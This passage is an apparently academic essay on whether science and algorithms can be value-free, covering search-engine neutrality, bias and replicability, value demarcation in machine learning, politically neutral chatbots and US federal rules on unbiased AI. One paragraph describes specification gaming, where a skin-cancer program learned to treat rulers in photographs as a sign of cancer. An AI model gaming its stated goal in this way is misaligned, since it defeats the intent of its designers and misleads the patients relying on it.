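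This is close to the gap argument and faces the same objection, that a coin toss could decide. Phillips-Brown replies that there is no neutral way to set up the toss. Suppose a newspaper will interview one candidate, picked at random from two Democrats and four Republicans. If every candidate has the same chance, a Republican gets the interview two times in three. If each party has the same chance, each Democrat is twice as likely to get it as each Republican. So no lottery is even-handed in every way. But an editor who uses the first lottery that comes to mind may not be serving any value, so the example doesn't quite prove that the choice must involve values.

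Values can *supplement* relevance by breaking ties, or *override* it by putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one. Only supplementing is unavoidable. In 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem, a small price-comparison site, fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s. The European Union later fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service over competitors. Google can't excuse this sort of favouritism by pointing out that perfect neutrality is impossible. But overriding relevance can also be right, as when a search engine refuses to show child sexual abuse images to people searching for them.

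Google could promise something narrower, for example that political values play no role in its rankings. Phillips-Brown calls this local neutrality and thinks companies can achieve it. But a company could keep this promise and still harm a small party. If its engineers give a lot of weight to how well known a subject is, pages about the party will rank low and the party will stay obscure. The party can fairly complain that the engineers could have chosen another weighting, unless its pages are less relevant on every weighting.

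Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself, and that people should ask which values affect the results and how. That seems right, but a promise of local neutrality can still be useful. It is easier for outsiders to check whether Google ranks its own products above better ones than to check whether it has weighed every relevant value well.

### Reasons to keep the ideal

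Menon and Stegenga (2023), in *Sisyphean science*, defend the value-free ideal while granting that value-free science may be impossible and even undesirable. They think scientists should "act as if science should be value-free". They compare this to a treasure hunt in a desert, where the treasure lies at the reachable point closest to a big red rock. Nobody can get to the rock, and nobody would want to, because it is full of snakes, but walking towards it is the best way to find the treasure. The rock stands for science without values, and the treasure for science with as few values as money, ethics and the need for useful results allow. Scientists can't head straight for the treasure, because they can only learn which values are removable by trying to remove them.

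Menon and Stegenga measure progress by the number of "bifurcation points", where people with different values would draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose a patient has a 30 per cent chance of cancer, and one doctor treats anything above 10 per cent as a positive result while another requires 50. If a second scan changes the chance to 4 per cent, or to 80, the doctors will agree about this patient, although they still disagree about how bad a missed cancer or a false positive is.

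This is good advice where better evidence is available. It helps less with the messages that are spam 60 per cent of the time, because more data on the same features won't change that figure. Removing values one at a time is also risky. Suppose a bank's records make women look less likely to repay loans than they are, and an engineer has added a correction, which she calls a fairness measure. A colleague looking for values to remove may delete the correction because of that label and leave the skewed records alone. Menon and Stegenga partly address this risk, since they want people with different outlooks to help expose hidden assumptions.

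Sikorski (2024), in *Values, Bias and Replicability*, argues that anyone who gives up the value-free ideal has to accept research practices that most scientists condemn. Industry-funded studies of the chemical bisphenol A tended to use a strain of rat that is less sensitive to it. None of the industry-funded studies found that it caused cancer, while 90 per cent of government-funded studies did. Sikorski says that Douglas can't object to this, because she lets values influence the choice of methods as long as they don't serve as evidence. That seems unfair to her, because she forbids letting interests dictate the conclusion, and a company does this when it picks its rats because they will show no harm.

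Sikorski's example of handedness is harder to answer. Different studies have linked dyslexia to left-handedness, to mixed handedness and to strong right-handedness. In 1990 the psychologist Dorothy Bishop showed by simulation that researchers who can define handedness after seeing their data are almost certain to find some link. This can happen even if they favour no particular conclusion and only want something to publish. Engineers can make the same mistake. If someone makes 20 useless changes to a spam filter, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent.

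Sikorski thinks such practices contribute to the replication crisis, though he doesn't call values its main cause. In a project published in 2015, researchers repeated 100 psychology experiments and got the original result in fewer than half. As one remedy, Sikorski proposes that scientists agree on conventions, such as a standard level of evidence, so that individuals can't choose whatever suits them. This would make results easier to compare, but the people who set the standard would still be deciding for everyone how to balance false alarms against misses.

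Gerhard Schurz, the defender of meta-induction, wants scientists to say a good deal about values, but only conditionally. In *Hypothetical value judgements*, he says they may recommend a course of action *if* one accepts a certain aim, provided they also describe the side effects. In December 2020 a commission of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences, called a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view". Schurz objects that no fact about the virus settles how much freedom people should give up for their health. A year later the academy presented two options, a strict lockdown for everyone or restrictions only for the unvaccinated, so people who disliked the option it preferred could reject it without rejecting the science.

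The method works best when only a few value questions are open. An engineer who has made ten yes-or-no choices that depend on values would have to describe 1,024 (2¹⁰) versions of her system to cover every combination. She also can't list choices she doesn't know she made, such as a choice of starting weights that happens to change how a filter treats new messages.

### Does the ideal hide choices?

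Critics reply that an ideal nobody can reach encourages people to hide their choices, even from themselves. Scientists who think of their work as value-free have little reason to look for values in it, so they leave the dominant group's assumptions unexamined. Menon and Stegenga accept this as an objection to pretending that science *is* value-free, which they also oppose. Someone can in principle pursue an ideal and admit every failure to reach it, but a company that advertises its neutrality has a commercial reason to admit very few.

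Whether the ideal does more good than harm is partly an empirical question. In *The value-free ideal of science*, Ambrosj, Dierickx and Desmond searched 18 articles for moral, political and professional reasons to keep the ideal or drop it. Five mentioned the argument that dropping it would damage public trust in science. Two mentioned the opposite argument, that trust will suffer if scientists keep up a false appearance of neutrality. Ambrosj and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to a shortage of relevant empirical studies.

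### Telling people about the values

If some values cannot be removed, the obvious remedy is to tell people about them. How well this works depends on how the values entered the algorithm.

Values often enter an algorithm when someone turns a vague goal into something a computer can predict. A company that wants to hire good employees may train a program to predict sales figures, because teamwork is hard to measure. Its engineers know they made this choice and can explain it, so applicants and managers can argue about whether it was a good one.

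Disclosure works less well when the engineers didn't foresee whom the errors would harm. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that selected patients for extra care, using past health care spending as a sign of need. Black patients tend to have less money to spend on care than other patients who are equally ill, so the program put them at a disadvantage. The designers could have published all their aims without revealing this. To find it, somebody had to compare the program's choices with other evidence of how ill the patients were.

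A learning algorithm can also meet its stated goal in a way nobody intended, which computer scientists call specification gaming. In the training photographs for one skin-cancer program, malignant growths were more likely to have a ruler next to them, and the program learned to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. Its designers hadn't chosen this, so they couldn't have disclosed it as one of their values. A mistake this crude will probably show up when the program is run on new photographs. It would be harder to notice that a program had learned one of several reasonable interpretations of its goal.

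Patients usually need to know how a program will affect them more than what its designers were thinking. But a company can disclose likely effects only if someone has predicted them, and people can use the disclosure only if they understand it.

### Putting the values into the question

The philosopher Wendy Parker's theory of epistemic projection, published in 2024, offers a way to use values without letting them bias the answer. As Schurz describes it, values shape the research question, but researchers then answer it by epistemic standards alone. Suppose a drug company funds a study of antidepressants rather than talking therapies because it sells antidepressants. Once the researchers have specified that they are asking which drug works best, and by what measure, the company's interests should not affect their choice of method. An honest study may find that none of the drugs works very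 well.

Sterkenburg's view that the loss function belongs to the problem has a similar effect. Once Karaca's bank has set its costs, the engineer only has to find the model with the lowest total cost. But if two models tie, she has to ask the bank to state the problem more precisely, and this may happen repeatedly.

People could also abuse epistemic projection by rewriting the question after seeing the results. The companies that tested bisphenol A might say that they had only asked about the less sensitive rats. Epistemic projection protects against this only if researchers fix the question beforehand and state it whenever they report the answer. Readers could then see that a study of those rats provides little evidence about the chemical's safety for anyone else.

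### Which influences are legitimate?

Someone who lets values into the inference itself needs a way to tell acceptable influences from unacceptable ones. Holman and Wilholt's *The new demarcation problem* (2022) compares existing answers without adding another. Some philosophers list permitted values, such as fairness. Others restrict what values may do. Elizabeth Anderson, for example, says they must not "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". Still others judge the influence of values by its consequences, by what the public expects of scientists, or by whether the scientific community is open to criticism.

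Anderson's rule excludes the choice of insensitive rats. But as Sikorski points out, it doesn't stop researchers who would be happy with *any* link between handedness and dyslexia. Sikorski doubts that a rule could catch every abuse without banning non-epistemic values from justification altogether. Catching every abuse is a demanding standard, though, and laws against fraud are worth having even though they miss some frauds.

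*Concerns about Contextual Values in Science and the Legitimate/Illegitimate Distinction* defends two reasons for wanting such a rule: to keep research reliable and to avoid imposing values on people who don't share them. It rejects two others, that the rule would preserve public trust and that some values are objectionable. A rule that keeps research reliable may still let an engineer impose her values on others. For example, she may publish accurate error rates for a filter but have chosen the balance of errors without asking its users.

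Streppel (2024), in *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, finds that most proposals about which values to allow in machine learning either name approved values or allow any value that doesn't reduce performance. Streppel suggests judging such rules by "contextual adequacy", meaning whether they lead to models that suit their purpose, users, methods and setting. High accuracy isn't enough, because a diagnostic program with an excellent record in one region may do harm in another where doctors trust it too much or too little.

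This is a good reason not to move a program to a new setting just because it scored well in the old one. But the test requires an agreed purpose. Streppel takes social justice as the purpose and prefers one approach to fairness because it serves that purpose. A county that mainly wanted fewer crimes by released defendants could apply the same test and reach a different conclusion. Streppel says that some purposes deserve outright rejection, but we can't decide whether to reject a purpose just by knowing what would be adequate for it.

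On the "democratic alignment" approach, scientists should use values that the public has endorsed democratically. *From Democratic Alignment to Systematic Value Pluralism* (2026) argues that applying this approach systematically would have a significant drawback. One problem is that if every laboratory weighed errors as the majority does, people in the minority might never learn what conclusions their own values would support.

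Johnson wants to consult experts on ethics and justice about each use of an algorithm. These experts could form a review board, which could have asked whether past spending was a good measure of medical need. The board could do less about a program that had learned to look for rulers, unless someone had first tested the program on new photographs. Expertise doesn't settle whose values should prevail either, since experts on justice disagree. If a board decided how many false alarms a county should tolerate, defendants and voters could ask what entitled it to do so. The board would have a better answer if it set out the options and let elected officials choose.

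### Can a chatbot be politically neutral?

People who want language models to be politically neutral are mostly asking for even-handedness. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral. Moderate opinions are political opinions too, and staying silent tends to help the stronger side. The political leanings of the people who write and rate the training material can also affect the model, even if nobody intends it. The points about moderation and silence don't depend on induction and would apply equally to a program that printed answers its makers had written.

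Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Suppose a user asks whether the government should spend more on schools:

| Approach | What the user gets | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | People may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | A related fact, such as current spending | The current figure may look like a recommendation |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
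| Output transparency | One view, with its bias labelled | The view may still persuade |
| Uniform neutrality | The same answer as everyone else | The model can't adapt to the user |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's politics | It may reinforce the user's bias |
| System transparency | An account of the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Users must know what the leanings are |

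Fisher and colleagues say that neutrality can be a matter of degree, but a model can't become more neutral in every way at once. If it gives everyone the same answer, it can't also match each user's politics.

They also tested which approaches models from 2024 and early 2025 took. On questions of political opinion, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave several views 99 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in 21 per cent of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8 per cent. Asked about the rights in the United Nations' declaration of human rights, GPT-4o answered directly 65 per cent of the time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views 69 per cent of the time. All these models now have successors, so the method is more interesting than the scores.

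The test measures how often a model's behaviour matches what the researchers wanted for each type of question. They decided that questions about human rights deserve direct answers and that questions of opinion deserve several views. Someone who thinks some of those rights are politically contested might regard Claude's answers as the more neutral. GPT-4o sorted all the answers, including its own, into categories. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, with an agreement rate of 75 per cent.

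Developers can run their own tests of whether a model treats opposite requests alike. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and one against it, then compare how willing the model was to help and how good the essays were. Somebody first has to choose the topics, decide which requests are opposites, and find a person or program to judge the essays. They must also decide when opposite requests deserve equal treatment, because a model that argued equally well that the Moon landings happened and that they were faked would get a perfect score. A model could also do well on every pair of requests while ignoring all political parties except the two largest.

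A tester can also keep the question the same and change what the model is told about the user. A model should be as likely to explain voter registration to someone in a conservative state as to someone in a liberal one. But the correct explanation may depend on the state, so the tester has to decide which differences between answers count as bias.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government now requires political neutrality in the language models it buys. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two principles. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by the director of the White House budget office, then told agencies how to apply them. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".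 "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

Truth-seeking resembles the value-free ideal, so the argument from induction applies to it. Someone has to decide which information is reliable and how much doubt calls for a warning, and those decisions may depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Ideological neutrality requires even-handedness, but the rule for developers covers only what they do on purpose, so a developer whose model leans left or right by accident has not broken it. The order's title names a fault that conservatives often find in language models, which may lead officials to look harder for bias in one direction than the other.

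Vought treats one principle as more important than the other for some uses. For example, he says truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality for a tool that summarises computer-security incidents. This fits Phillips-Brown's idea that neutrality depends on what a system is for.

Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the methods and results of the seller's own bias tests, for which the guidance suggests pairs of prompts on political topics. Because this request is optional, an agency can meet the minimum requirements without seeing a test of political bias. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

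The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its purchasing staff dated 8 May, goes further. Staff must require a plan for testing and reducing bias, and the letter mentions independent tests with prompt pairs. Before buying a system that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the department must also assess its likely impact and get approval from its lawyers and its chief AI officer. This is a kind of review board, but with officials instead of the scholars Johnson has in mind. For now, the letter exempts management and operating contracts because the department finds the policy hard to apply to research.

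An elected government has a good claim to choose the values of the tools its own staff use. The guidance doesn't regulate models sold to anyone else. But if a company finds it cheaper to maintain one version of its chatbot, it may give the version it built for federal agencies to everyone, including users in other countries who had no vote on what counts as neutral.
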